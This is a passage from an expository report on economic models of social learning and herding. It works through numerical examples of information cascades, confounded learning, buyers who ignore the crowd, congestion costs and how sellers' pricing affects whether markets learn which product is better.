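The public belief can nevertheless drift back to 50% and stay there. When the odds are close to even, a purchase of A widens the gap between the public odds and 1 by about 44%, while a purchase of B narrows it by about 22%. B sells twice as often, so the average change is zero, as the martingale property requires. But the changes compound, so one purchase of A and two of B leave the gap at 1.44 × 0.78 × 0.78, or about 87% of its former size, and it tends to shrink over time. Smith and Sørensen use this difference between averaging and compounding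 to show that confounded learning is stable, meaning that a belief that comes close enough to 50% has a positive probability of converging to it.

Suppose buyers start out 60% sure that A is the more powerful machine. In this example no purchase can take the public belief across 50%, so it ends at either 50% or 100%. Its average final value must be 60%, so it reaches 100% in only a fifth of markets. Buyers therefore find out which machine is more powerful one time in three if it is A, and never if it is B.

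Once learning is confounded, about 28% of buyers choose a machine they would have rejected had they known the truth. Each machine suits half the buyers, so this isn't a herd on an inferior product. Still, B permanently keeps two-thirds of the market, even though it would have only half if everyone knew which machine was which.

Confounding requires that the same news attracts some buyers to A and drives others away, and that the two responses cancel at some belief. In the guarantee example, power-seekers respond more strongly when the odds are high and quiet-seekers when they are low, so the responses balance at some belief whenever between 20% and 80% of buyers want power. With 60% wanting power, they balance at a public belief of about 35%. A third product would make confounding much less likely, because it would take a coincidence for two market shares to be independent of the truth at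 the same belief.

### Tastes that keep purchases informative

Differences in taste can also prevent cascades. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), in *Social learning with private and common values*, let each person's payoff depend on her choice, the state of the world and her private preference. They prove that under weak conditions people's choices always reveal the state as the number of people grows.

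In one such market, everyone values the better product's extra quality at 1. Buyers differ in how much they like A's design compared with B's, with values spread evenly from −2 to 2. Their signals are right only 70% of the time, which would soon lead to a cascade in the binary model. In this market, however, some buyers are always close to indifferent, so their signals still affect what they buy. When the public belief that A is better is 95%, the next buyer chooses A with probability 72.6% if it is better and 70.8% if it is worse. Purchases therefore remain informative, and the better product ends up with 75% of sales. The other 25% go to people who like the worse product's design enough to outweigh its lower quality.

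In this market, learning that A is better never makes a buyer more likely to choose B, although a buyer who dislikes A's design may still choose B. Different buyers' responses to good news about A therefore can't cancel out the way they do when some buyers want power and others want quiet.

With bounded signals, tastes must also vary enough. If tastes ranged only from −1/2 to 1/2, everyone would buy A once the public belief in it passed 87.5%, whatever their tastes and signals. Unbounded signals would make up for this narrower range, because some buyers would still have reason to switch.

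Learning is slow when tastes vary this much, since a purchase may only mean that the buyer liked the design. When the public belief is 50%, about 26 purchases provide as much information on average as one visible signal. When it is 95%, it takes about 450. Goeree and colleagues find that beliefs may favour the wrong state for a long time and then suddenly shift to the right one.

### If buyers misjudge each other's tastes

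So far, buyers have known how common each taste is, but not which buyer has which taste. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study buyers who are wrong about how common each taste is. People in their model start with private signals and then observe the choices of a random sample of others over time. If they know the distribution of tastes, they eventually learn the truth. But an arbitrarily small error about that distribution can leave everyone certain of the same state, whichever state is true.

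For example, suppose that in a simplified market A's quality advantage over B can be any number from −1 to 1, and tastes range evenly from −2 to 2, as before. Buyers arrive in large groups. Each group sees the previous group's market shares and assumes that those buyers knew A's quality advantage. It therefore expects A's share to be 50% if the products are equally good, plus one percentage point for every 0.04 of A's quality advantage.

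Suppose A's design is slightly more popular than buyers realise, so that its share is always one point higher than they expect. If one group thinks the products are equally good, A gets 51% of its purchases. The next group infers an advantage of 0.04 and gives A 52%, so the group after that infers 0.08. After 25 groups, buyers are convinced that A has the largest possible advantage. They would reach the same conclusion if A were worse, because each group's purchases depend on what it believes about quality rather than on quality itself.

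In this market, the error would be harmless if the advantage could only be −1 or 1. Buyers would expect A's share to be either 25% or 75%, so they would be unlikely to mistake 26% for 75%. Frick and colleagues likewise find that the harm depends on how many different things people are uncertain about. The harm also depends on what people misjudge. Slightly underestimating other buyers' information can speed up learning, as the work on inefficient learning showed, but a slight error about their tastes can prevent it.

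### Three possible states

Even when tastes are identical, the two-state theorem needs modification for markets with three or more possible states. Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *A General Analysis of Sequential Social Learning*, prove that people learn to choose correctly for every possible set of payoffs if and only if signals are "totally unbounded." This means that, for any event, some private signals bring its probability arbitrarily close to 0 and others bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A single buyer must therefore be able to become nearly certain of any one state.

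Ordinary measurements don't meet this condition. Suppose the dust in a new apartment building is coarse (1), medium (2) or fine (3). Each resident takes a reading that equals the true number plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A very low reading is nearly conclusive evidence of coarse dust, and a very high one of fine dust, but no reading is conclusive evidence of medium dust. The strongest evidence for medium dust is a reading of exactly 2, and a resident who initially thought all three equally likely would then put only 45% on medium.

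Residents who copy each other can still learn which filter to buy. Suppose there is a filter for each grade of dust, and a buyer's loss is the number of grades by which she misses. The public belief is 90% for coarse dust, 9% for medium and 1% for fine, so most people buy the coarse filter. A buyer with a reading of 4 revises these figures to about 35%, 43% and 22%. She buys the medium filter because the coarse one is probably wrong, even though she isn't confident that the medium one is right.

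*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, by Navin Kartik, SangMok Lee, Tianhao Liu and Daniel Rappoport, builds a general condition, *excludability*, on this difference. A single buyer must be able to displace any wrong choice, even if she can't identify the right one. For every pair of options, signals must be able to provide arbitrarily strong evidence for the states in which the first is better, relative to those in which the second is better, and vice versa. If they can, buyers learn to choose correctly whatever belief they start with.

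The filters meet this condition. The coarse filter beats the medium one if the dust is coarse but loses to it if the dust is medium or fine, and extreme readings can separate these cases in either direction. If buyers overreact and start herding on the fine filter, a low enough reading can end that herd too.

Kartik and colleagues show that this works for additive errors whenever the preference between any two options switches at most once as the state increases, and errors become rare fast enough as they get larger. Normal errors meet the second condition, but the Laplace errors discussed earlier don't.

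### Buying, staying out or selling

An example in which extreme evidence isn't enough comes from Chen. An asset may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued, and each investor gets a reading like those of the dust, with these states numbered 1 to 3. Buying a large amount pays off if the asset is undervalued, because its price will recover, and also if it is overvalued, because investors can ride the bubble. The payoffs are:

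| | Undervalued | Fairly valued | Overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a large amount | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a small amount | −2 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose first that selling is impossible. An investor should stay out only if she thinks the asset is more than 50% likely to be fairly valued. If the three states are equally likely at the start, no reading can raise that probability above 45%. So everyone buys from the start, and one time in three they are all wrong forever. This happens even though readings can be arbitrarily strong evidence for any one state over any other.

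Allowing investors to sell restores learning from every starting belief. If the three states start out equally likely, the first investor sells if her reading is above about 3.0. She does so with probability 2% if the asset is undervalued, 16% if it is fairly valued and 50% if it is overvalued, so a purchase is evidence against overvaluation. After two purchases, overvaluation is unlikely enough that a third investor with a reading near 2.5 stays out. Once investors have nearly ruled out one state, they only have to distinguish between the other two, which strong readings can do.

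Excludability still fails here because the comparison between buying and staying out hasn't changed. Excludability guarantees learning, but learning can occur without it when there are more than two options. Preventing investors from expressing what they know is only part of the problem with a short list of options. Selling helps because it lets investors with high readings act differently from those with low ones.

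The distribution of errors matters too. If errors follow a Gumbel distribution, in which large positive errors are much more common than large negative ones, no reading can raise the odds of fair value against undervaluation by a factor of more than about 2.7. Once investors are confident enough that the asset is undervalued, no reading can change their minds. Chen shows that, with such errors, investors can wrongly herd on buying from any starting belief that gives all three states some chance, even if they can sell.

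### Escapability

Chen uses *escapability* for the requirement, mentioned earlier, that signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against each option. It compares all the states in which some alternative beats the option with those in which the option is strictly best. If escapability fails, a wrong herd is possible from at least one starting belief. A weaker version, pairwise escapability, compares one state with another. If even this version fails, a wrong herd is possible from every starting belief that gives each state some chance.

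A buyer may stick with an option despite overwhelming evidence against it, because she may be sure that something else is better without knowing what, and each alternative may still look worse on average. Excludability rules this out by comparing options two at a time, but learning doesn't always require a condition this strong.

In many ordered settings this gap disappears. Suppose that there are finitely many options, each state has a single best option, each option is best over an unbroken range of states, and higher readings always favour higher states. Chen proves that buyers learn from every starting belief if escapability holds. Chen also proves that if it fails, they may herd wrongly from every starting belief that gives each state some chance. The two versions of escapability are equivalent in these settings.

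The test is even simpler with additive errors, where buyers learn if and only if readings can provide arbitrarily strong evidence for each state against each other state. The filters meet this condition with normal errors, as do the investors who can sell. The result doesn't cover investors who can only buy or stay out, because buying is best at both ends of the range but not in the middle.

### When the starting belief decides

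In a working-paper version of their article, Kartik and colleagues made a conjecture implying that, when buyers have two options, the starting belief matters no more with many states than with two. Chen disproves the conjecture with a counterexample that we can restate for vacuum cleaners.

Exactly one of three possibilities is true: A has an exceptional motor, B has a hidden fault, or neither. B is the better buy only in the third case, and a buyer who chooses wrongly loses the same amount whichever product is better. Half the buyers test A's motor and half inspect B for the fault, but nobody knows which check another buyer made. A check can provide arbitrarily strong evidence for or against the possibility it concerns, but it doesn't change the relative likelihood of the other two.

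Suppose that A having an exceptional motor and B having a fault are each at least as likely as neither being true. Everyone then buys A. A buyer who finds that A's motor is ordinary still thinks B is at least as likely to be faulty as not. One who finds no fault in B still buys A because its motor is at least as likely to be exceptional as ordinary. No single buyer can rule out both reasons for choosing A, so the cascade never ends.

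But from almost every starting belief outside this region, buyers learn the truth. Suppose the chances are 4 in 14 for an exceptional motor, 3 in 14 for a fault and 7 in 14 for neither. After two purchases of A, an exceptional motor is slightly more likely than neither. From then on, buyers who inspect B choose A whatever they find, so each further purchase of A is evidence only about A's motor. If the run of A purchases never ended, the odds of an exceptional motor against neither would grow without limit while the odds of a fault against neither stayed at about 0.72, and buyers would become certain that A has an exceptional motor. If A doesn't have one, some buyer will eventually break the run.

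The exceptions outside the region occur only when the chances balance exactly. Suppose each of the two reasons for buying A has a 3 in 14 chance of being true, and there is an 8 in 14 chance that neither is. The two reasons then stay equally likely during a run of A purchases. Each purchase halves the gap between 1 and the odds of each reason relative to neither, so the public belief approaches one-third for each of the three possibilities. This is called a limit cascade. If B is the better buy, there is about an 8% chance that everyone buys A.

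In this market, buyers who learn which product is right also learn why. They should buy A whether A has an exceptional motor or B has a fault, but the public belief can't settle on a mixture of these two possibilities without entering the region where everyone buys A whatever their private signals. The conjecture had assumed that at least one endless sequence of purchases could occur in both cases, but no sequence can in the counterexample.

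A public announcement can therefore have a lasting effect that it couldn't have with two states. News that makes a fault in B somewhat less likely may move the belief out of the cascade region, and buyers will then almost always learn the truth, even though the news itself did not establish it.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the checks. If a poor result for A's motor also becomes slight evidence against a fault in B, each purchase of A makes a poor result less likely and so slightly raises the odds of that fault. This moves the belief towards the cascade region. Chen proves that a wrong herd is then possible from every starting belief that gives all three possibilities some chance, however slight the evidence is. If a poor result is instead slight evidence for a fault, buyers still learn from almost every starting belief outside the region.

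Investors who can only buy or stay out can form a wrong herd in a different way. Suppose they start with chances of 50% that the asset is undervalued, 40% that it is fairly valued and 10% that it is overvalued. An unbroken run of purchases makes them certain that it is undervalued. But if enough investors stay out first, the chances of undervaluation and overvaluation move closer together, and later purchases can then lead to beliefs at which everyone buys. Chen shows that this can happen from any starting belief at which not everyone already buys, as long as each of the three possibilities has some chance.

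## Does it help if some buyers ignore the crowd?

When private signals are too weak to break a wrong herd, buyers who never joined it may supply the missing information. Some buyers follow a modest signal of their own because they can't see the crowd, distrust it or want to avoid it, and their purchases reveal those signals. These buyers usually choose less accurately than if they followed the crowd. Buyers who choose at random reveal nothing about quality.

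### Guinea pigs

The simplest way to keep buyers independent is to have some of them choose before they can see anyone else's purchase. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied this strategy and called the early buyers guinea pigs. In the binary model with signals that are right 70% of the time, each guinea pig's purchase reveals her signal, and everyone who comes later sees all the purchases. The probability that the market settles on the better product is 75% with no guinea pigs, 81% with two, 93% with ten and 97.5% with twenty.

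Ten guinea pigs make on average about 0.4 more mistakes in total than the first ten buyers in an ordinary market. Each later buyer's chance of a mistake falls by about 17 percentage points, so the gains to three later buyers outweigh the loss. The guinea pigs get none of this benefit, so somebody has to arrange for them to go first.

Sgroi also uses the strategy to explain firms' promotional activity. In this example, ten early triallists would cut the worse product's chance of winning the market from 25% to 7%, so a seller has good reason to recruit them if he knows his product is better, but not if he knows it is worse.

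### Buyers who happen to see nobody

If only a fixed number of buyers choose without seeing earlier purchases, there is still some chance that later buyers will herd permanently on the inferior product. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) showed in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* that these isolated buyers can remove this risk, even with bounded signals, if they keep arriving but become ever rarer. For example, buyer *n* might see no earlier purchases with probability 1/*n* and all of them otherwise, with later buyers unable to tell which happened.

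In the binary model, two purchases of A still start a cascade among buyers who can see them. During the cascade, only an isolated buyer with a signal for B buys B, so a purchase of B reveals her signal and multiplies the odds for A by 3/7. A purchase of A by buyer *n* is weak evidence for A, because she would have bought B if she had been isolated with a signal for B. It multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.3/*n*)/(1 − 0.7/*n*), or roughly 1 + 0.4/*n*. If the first thousand buyers all choose A, these small increases raise the odds for A to about 46 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the ordinary binary model.

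Infinitely many isolated buyers arrive, because the sum of 1/*n* grows without limit and buyers are isolated independently of one another. Whichever product is better, infinitely many of these buyers get signals against the leading product. Each of their purchases moves the public belief by an amount that doesn't shrink unless the belief is approaching certainty. The public belief has to settle, so, as in the proof for unbounded signals, it can settle only on the truth.

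Isolated buyers keep choosing the wrong product 30% of the time, but buyer *n* has only a 1/*n* chance of being isolated. Her chance of being isolated and choosing wrongly is therefore 0.3/*n*, which goes to zero as *n* grows. Nearly everyone else eventually follows an accurate public belief, so the probability that buyer *n* chooses correctly tends to 1. A herd in the strict sense never forms, because isolated buyers occasionally make contrary purchases. Between the thousandth buyer and the millionth, about seven buyers are isolated on average, and about two of them choose wrongly.

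Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for any chance of isolation that tends to zero but sums to infinity over all buyers. If the *n*th buyer's chance were 1/*n*², fewer than two buyers would be isolated on average, and a wrong herd could last. If the chance stayed at 1%, the public belief would still converge to the truth, but 0.3% of buyers would go on choosing wrongly forever. The isolated buyers can even see a few early purchases, as long as no combination of those purchases could outweigh every signal they might have.

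In the paper's contrasting example, a known set of buyers, such as those in prime-numbered positions, sees no earlier purchases. Learning then fails by the paper's definition, because these buyers never become more accurate. But everyone else sees ever more independent purchases and learns the truth, and prime numbers become so rare that the share of wrong purchases still falls to zero.

A more serious limitation is that buyers learn slowly. If the *n*th buyer has a 1/*n* chance of being isolated, it takes about 12,000 buyers to produce ten isolated ones on average, and about 270 million to produce twenty. Raising the chance to 1/√*n* would produce about 2,000 isolated buyers among the first million, but 600 of them would choose the wrong product.

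Showing everyone less of the purchase history can't replace having some buyers who ignore the crowd. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that with bounded signals, learning fails if each buyer sees at most one earlier purchase, or a fixed number picked at random. Buyers in those markets still copy the few people they see. With unbounded signals, almost any pattern of observation allows learning, but too many isolated buyers can prevent it. If each buyer sees an average of three earlier purchases, each shown or hidden independently at random, about 5% of buyers see none, however late they arrive, and their mistakes never disappear.

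### Overconfident buyers

A buyer who can see the crowd may still ignore it because she overrates her own signal. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) use this behavior to explain how overconfidence can persist. Groups in which nearly everyone herds make poor use of what their members know. Overconfident people, whom Bernardo and Welch call entrepreneurs, act on their own information and so reveal it to the rest of the group.

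Suppose that 5% of buyers in the binary model are overconfident and always follow their own signals, and nobody else can identify them. During a cascade on A, B gets 3.5% of purchases if it is better and 1.5% if it is worse, so later buyers can eventually tell which product is better. This is slow, because even in a wrong cascade about 34 purchases provide, on average, only as much information as one visible signal. The public belief still converges to the truth, and in the long run only 1.5% of purchases are wrong, all of them by overconfident buyers. Without them, a quarter of markets would settle on the worse product.

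Milder overconfidence would end those mistakes but bring back a small risk of a wrong herd. If an overconfident buyer believes her signal is right 99% of the time, she too joins the crowd once the public odds pass 99 to 1. From then on, no buyer's choice reveals her signal, and the herd is wrong in fewer than one market in a hundred.

Entrepreneurs make more mistakes than other people, and in Bernardo and Welch's model they die more often as a result. The best share of entrepreneurs for the group balances the information they provide against these losses. That share depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate people's private information is. The share that survives in the long run may differ from the best one, because it reflects a trade-off between the fitness of the group and that of its overconfident members.

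### Underrating other people's information

Arieli and colleagues consider a different mistake, which they call condescension. Each buyer interprets her own signal correctly but underestimates how informative other buyers' signals are. She therefore gives the crowd too little weight, and her purchase depends more on her own signal.

Their threshold uses the exponent α from the discussion of efficient learning, which is higher when strong signals are rarer. Let α̃ be the exponent that buyers believe applies to everyone else. If it differs from the true α, learning succeeds if and only if

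*0 < α̃ − α < 1,*

and whenever it succeeds it is also efficient.

The two limits come from what happens during a long run of purchases of the same product. After *n* purchases, buyers' doubt about that product has fallen roughly like *n* to the power −1/α̃, because they judge each purchase by what they believe about other people's signals. A contrary purchase requires a private belief about as extreme as that doubt, and the true α determines how often such beliefs occur. The chance of a contrary purchase therefore shrinks like *n* to the power −α/α̃ if the run is wrong and −(α + 1)/α̃ if it is right. As before, a run can last only if these chances have a finite sum. Learning requires that wrong runs end and right runs can last, so α/α̃ must be at most 1 and (α + 1)/α̃ must be above 1.

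Here are the results when private beliefs are in fact uniform, so that α is 1:

| What buyers believe α to be | Believed chance of a private belief below 1% | Chance of a contrary purchase, wrong run | Chance of a contrary purchase, right run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.4% | like 1/*n*² | like 1/*n*⁴ | Wrong herds can last |
| 1 (correct) | 1% | like 1/*n* | like 1/*n*² | Learning, but not efficient |
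| 3/2 | 0.17% | like 1/*n*^(2/3) | like 1/*n*^(4/3) | Efficient learning |
| 2 | 0.03% | like 1/*n*^(1/2) | like 1/*n* | No herd ever lasts |

Buyers who overrate each other's information trust the crowd too much and can herd on the worse product, even though signals are unbounded. Buyers who underrate it too much keep switching products forever. Buyers who underrate it mildly can learn efficiently however rare strong signals are, which buyers who judge each other correctly can't do when α is 1 or more. Each buyer who underrates the others would still do better for herself if she judged them correctly, so the gain is another externality.

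This threshold would be hard to apply to an actual market because it concerns how fast the chance of a strong signal falls as the required strength increases, which sales records can hardly show. If buyers thought every strong signal was half as common as it is, α̃ would still equal α, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Buyers put off by popularity

Some buyers avoid a popular product because popularity has drawbacks, such as a longer wait. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) adds this congestion to the standard model with bounded signals. Choosing the better product is worth 1, and a buyer loses *k* times some measure of how many earlier buyers chose the same product. If this loss can grow large enough, no herd lasts. Eventually someone will switch even if she is nearly certain that the popular product is better, though her switch may reveal nothing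 about her signal.

Suppose customers choose between two restaurants, and each has a private signal that is right two times in three. Each earlier customer at a restaurant lowers the next one's payoff there by 0.1, so she would choose a restaurant she knew to be worse if it had had ten fewer customers. Once the public belief that A is better reaches 99%, a customer's own signal leaves her between about 98.0% and 99.5% sure. Her signal could affect her choice only if A's lead were between 9.6 and 9.9 customers, which is impossible because the lead is a whole number. Whatever her signal, she goes to A if its lead is nine and to B if its lead is ten. Customers then alternate forever and learn nothing more, so this is a cascade without a herd. Each restaurant gets half of these customers, although everyone is almost sure that A is better.

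At a public belief of 90%, signals matter whenever A is seven or eight customers ahead, so customers would still be learning. In this example the public belief can't settle until it is above 96% or below 4%, whereas without congestion it could never go above 80% or below 20%. Reducing the congestion cost per customer to 0.01 makes the final belief stronger, above 99.6% or below 0.4%, because each customer then changes the balance between the restaurants by less. But A may then have to get almost a hundred customers ahead before anyone switches. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slower when congestion costs are smaller.

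The outcome is different if the cost of choosing a product depends on its share of earlier purchases. Suppose the better of two vacuum cleaners, A and B, is worth $100 more, and each buyer pays a fee in dollars equal to the percentage of earlier buyers who chose the same one. A buyer then chooses A if her probability that A is better exceeds A's share of past sales. If every buyer's probability exceeds that share whatever her signal, everyone buys A, and its share rises until some buyers' signals affect their choices again. Once sales are large, one purchase hardly changes the share, so it can't keep jumping over the range in which signals matter, as happens with the restaurant customers. Buyers therefore learn which product is better, and its share of sales approaches 100%.

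Eyster and colleagues suggest that a planner could charge such a fee and return the money to later buyers whatever they choose. Unlike the subsidies for contrary purchases discussed earlier, the fee doesn't require the planner to work out the public belief, but its size matters. If the fee is twice as large, buyers still learn which product is better, but a quarter of them buy the other one to save money. If it is half as large, a herd can last once even buyers whose signals favor the other product would be more than 75% sure of the leading one. When signals are right 70% of the time, this requires a public belief of at least 87.5%, so up to one herd in eight could be wrong.

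### When buyers should see each other's choices

When buyers can't see earlier purchases, their choices still respond to ordinary signals, but very strong signals are harder to recognise from those choices. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off with three buyers in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*. They ask whether buyer 3, who sees both earlier purchases, chooses better if buyer 2 has seen buyer 1's purchase.

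Suppose first that every signal is right 90% of the time and that an indifferent buyer chooses B. If buyer 2 can't see buyer 1's purchase, both purchases reveal their buyers' signals, and buyer 3 is right 97.2% of the time. If buyer 2 can see it, buyer 3's overall accuracy falls to 93.6%. This is because buyer 2 chooses B whenever buyer 1 did, whatever her own signal, and buyer 3 then can't infer that signal from her purchase.

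Now suppose there are three possible signals:

| Signal | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable to A | 10% | 40% |
| Favourable to A | 80% | 60% |
| Conclusive for A | 10% | 0% |

If buyer 2 sees buyer 1 choose B and still chooses A, she must have a conclusive signal, so buyer 3 knows that A is better. If buyer 2 had not seen buyer 1's choice, an ordinary favourable signal could have led her to choose A, and buyer 3 would usually choose B. Letting buyer 2 see buyer 1's choice therefore raises buyer 3's accuracy, but only from 76.6% to 77.05%, because this sequence is rare.

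Noguchi and colleagues then vary how common conclusive signals are. Each buyer has the same chance of getting one, whichever product is better, and otherwise gets an ordinary signal. When ordinary signals are right 70% of the time, buyer 3's chance of a mistake is as follows:

| Buyers with a conclusive signal | Buyer 2 sees nothing | Buyer 2 sees buyer 1's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
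| 30% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

Full observation does better once more than about 32% of buyers get conclusive signals. This cutoff depends heavily on how accurate ordinary signals are. It is 13% if those signals are right 60% of the time and 78% if they are right 90% of the time.

For larger markets, Noguchi and colleagues vary the number of guinea pigs, who buy without seeing earlier purchases, while everyone after them sees all earlier purchases. When conclusive signals are rare, the last buyer does best if everyone before her is isolated. As these signals become more common, she does best if only the first few buyers are isolated, and eventually if nobody is. When ordinary signals are right 70% of the time and the number of buyers is odd, isolating everyone before the last buyer is best in a market of any size if at most about 12% of buyers get conclusive signals. Above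 that share, the best number of guinea pigs eventually stops growing with the market.

Even with unbounded signals, letting every buyer see all earlier choices isn't always best. With uniform private beliefs, the calculations in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* imply that the ninth buyer does best if seven or all eight of the earlier buyers choose without seeing what others chose.

These comparisons count only the last buyer's accuracy. That measure suits a manager who hears from several experts better than it suits a market. If buyer 2's mistakes count as much as buyer 3's, the 32% cutoff in the three-buyer example falls to about 14%, because buyer 2 benefits from seeing buyer 1's purchase. No rule works for all signals. Noguchi and colleagues prove that if the last buyer sees everyone, any pattern of observation among the earlier buyers can be the single best one for some combination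 of signals and starting beliefs.

### When copying makes a herd more informative

So far in this report, buyers who copy the crowd have added little or nothing to what others know. Antić and Pei (2026) find in *Informative Imitation* that copying can make a herd more informative when buyers see only recent purchases. In their model, people decide whether to adopt a new product that may be good or bad. Some adopt it either way, because it costs them little. The others, whom we call doubters, want it only if it is good. A fraction of all buyers know its quality. Each buyer sees how many of the last few people adopted it, but nobody knows how long it has been available.

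Suppose half the buyers are doubters, 20% of buyers know the quality, and each buyer sees the last five decisions. If uninformed doubters never adopt, 60% of buyers adopt a good product and 50% adopt a bad one. Five adoptions in a row are then about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as likely for a good product as for a bad one.

Now suppose that uninformed doubters adopt whenever the last five people did. If the product is good, a run of five adoptions never ends once it has started, so in the long run every buyer sees one. If the product is bad, each buyer has a 10% chance of being an informed doubter who declines, so runs keep ending and restarting, and only about 14% of buyers see five adoptions in a row. A buyer is now 7.2 times as likely to see five in a row if the product is good as if it is bad.

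A buyer who sees five adoptions in a row can't tell whether the run includes five adoptions or five hundred. When uninformed doubters copy the crowd, those five are more likely to be part of a long run that many informed buyers could have ended but didn't. The information still comes from buyers who would go against the crowd if they had reason to. If buyers see only one earlier decision, copying doesn't change how informative that decision is.

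This can make copying self-reinforcing. If an uninformed doubter needs evidence of at least 4 to 1 before adopting, she should join a run of five only if other doubters do. Joining the run and ignoring it are both equilibria, and Antić and Pei prove that no type of buyer is worse off in the equilibrium with more copying.

The result can reverse if people don't know the product exists until they see someone adopt it or learn its quality directly. After a long gap, only an informed buyer can restart adoption, so a restart is stronger evidence that the product is good than an ordinary adoption. Copying makes these restarts rarer because it keeps people aware of the product. When few buyers are informed and most would adopt regardless of quality, the loss of restarts outweighs the benefit of longer runs of adoption, and a herd becomes less informative as more uninformed doubters join it.

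## Do sellers' prices help the better product or protect the worse one?

So far, A and B have sold at equal, fixed prices. Letting sellers set prices might help the better product, because a firm that buyers doubt can offer a discount and stay in the market until its quality becomes known. It might also protect the worse product, if the leading firm cuts its price to win over the few buyers whose purchases of the rival product would have exposed the mistake.

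### One seller with one price

In *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, Welch (1992) studied companies that sell new shares to one investor after another. Later investors learn from earlier purchases, so an offering succeeds or fails quickly. Welch found that an issuer may set the price low enough to rule out failure, even if it doesn't mind risk.

The signals of the binary model show when this pays. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing, costs nothing to make and sells at one fixed price. Each buyer's signal is right with probability *p*. A buyer who is indifferent buys, since the seller could always persuade her by taking off a fraction of a cent. Only three prices are worth considering:

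- At 1 − *p*, even a first buyer with an unfavourable signal buys. Everyone after her does the same, and nobody learns anything.
- At 1/2, the first buyer follows her signal. If she buys, everyone else does too, because a second buyer with an unfavourable signal values the product at exactly 1/2. Two refusals in a row end sales for good.
- At *p*, the first buyer again follows her signal, but now her refusal is enough to end sales, and it takes two purchases in a row to start a buying cascade.

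The chance of a buying cascade is 1/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)) at the middle price and (1 − 2*p* + 2*p*²)/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)) at the high one. Multiplying by the price gives the seller's average revenue per buyer in a long-lived market:

| Accuracy of signals (*p*) | Price 1 − *p* | Price 1/2 | Price *p* | Chance that a worthless product sells to everyone at the best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40¢ | 33¢ | 21¢ | 100% |
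| 70% | 30¢ | 32¢ | 26¢ | 38% |
| 90% | 10¢ | 27¢ | 41¢ | 1% |

The low price is best for the seller if buyers' signals are right less than about 68% of the time, and the high price is best if the signals are right more than about 77% of the time. So when buyers know little, the seller prefers a price at which they can't learn from one another, and a worthless product sells as well as a good one.

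### A seller who can change the price

In *Monopoly pricing in the binary herding model* (Bose, Orosel and colleagues, 2007), the seller sets a new price for each buyer. The seller sees the same purchases as everyone else and has no private information about quality. Whatever the public belief about quality, the seller has two sensible ways to make a sale: charge a high price that only a buyer with a favourable signal will accept, or a low price that any buyer will accept. The buyer's decision reveals her signal only when the price is high.

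With *p* = 0.7 and the same $1 product, the choice looks like this:

| Public belief that the product is good | High price | Average revenue at the high price | Low price, which everyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70¢ | 35¢ | 30¢ |
| 70%, after one sale at the high price | 84¢ | 49¢ | 50¢ |
| 84%, after two sales | 93¢ | 59¢ | 70¢ |

At a belief of 84%, the high price costs the seller 11 cents on the current sale. But it also reveals one more signal, which would raise the price that everyone will pay from 70 cents to an average of 72. A seller who discounts each successive sale by less than about 15% will therefore keep the high price for at least one more buyer. A seller who switches to the low price at 84% sells to everybody from then on, and the product is worthless in about 16% of those cases.

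*Dynamic Monopoly Pricing and Herding* describes the early high prices as a subsidy to learning, but finds that the seller still generally ends up selling to everyone or leaving the market. Bose and colleagues show that if signals are noisy and a bad product costs more to make than it is worth, the seller may stop the learning at a middling belief that the product is good, but not at a somewhat higher one.

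Starting with a high price makes sense only if later buyers can see what earlier ones paid. In a two-period model by Caminal and Vives, which Bose and colleagues discuss for contrast, later buyers see how much of a product sold but not its price, so sellers start with low prices to make their products look popular.

### Two competing sellers

Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky (2022), in *The implications of pricing on social learning*, put two firms in the market. The better product is worth 1 to every buyer and the worse one nothing, and neither costs anything to make. In each period:

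1. Both firms look at all past prices and purchases, and set their prices at the same time. Prices can't be negative.
2. One buyer arrives and sees the two prices, the whole history and her own private signal.
3. She buys A, B or neither, and the next period begins.

The firms don't know whose product is better. In the main version, each firm maximises only its expected revenue from the current buyer.

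With bounded signals, the answer depends on how many buyers have nearly the strongest possible signal, because these buyers are the likely nonconformists. Signals have *vanishing margins* if the density of private beliefs falls to zero at both ends of their range, so that extremely few buyers are close to either limit. An earlier version, *The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning* (Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky, 2019), called this *vanishing likelihood*.

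The main theorem shows that if signals are unbounded, or bounded with vanishing margins, the public belief converges to the truth from every starting belief and in every equilibrium, and the probability that a buyer chooses the better product tends to 1. If signals are bounded without vanishing margins, the belief never converges to the truth, and one firm eventually sells to everybody, possibly the one with the worse product.

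### How the leader treats its last few doubters

The paper gives two signal distributions that differ in just this respect. In both, private beliefs lie between 25% and 75%. The first spreads them evenly, as in the bounded example from earlier sections. The second has a triangular density, highest at 50% and zero at both ends.

Let the better product be worth $100, and suppose that the public odds for A have reached 57 to 1. The most sceptical buyer possible has a signal of 3 to 1 for B, so she is still 95% sure of A. If A costs $90, she expects to gain $5 from buying it. She would also expect to gain $5 from B if B were free. At $90, then, A can sell to everyone whatever its rival does. A higher price would bring in more from each sale but would lose some doubters:

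| A's price, with B free | Even spread: buyers lost | Even spread: average revenue | Triangular: buyers lost | Triangular: average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 0% | $90.00 | 0% | $90.00 |
| $91 | 2.3% | $88.91 | 0.2% | $90.82 |
| $92 | 5.2% | $87.21 | 1.0% | $91.09 |
| $93 | 9.0% | $84.65 | 2.8% | $90.36 |

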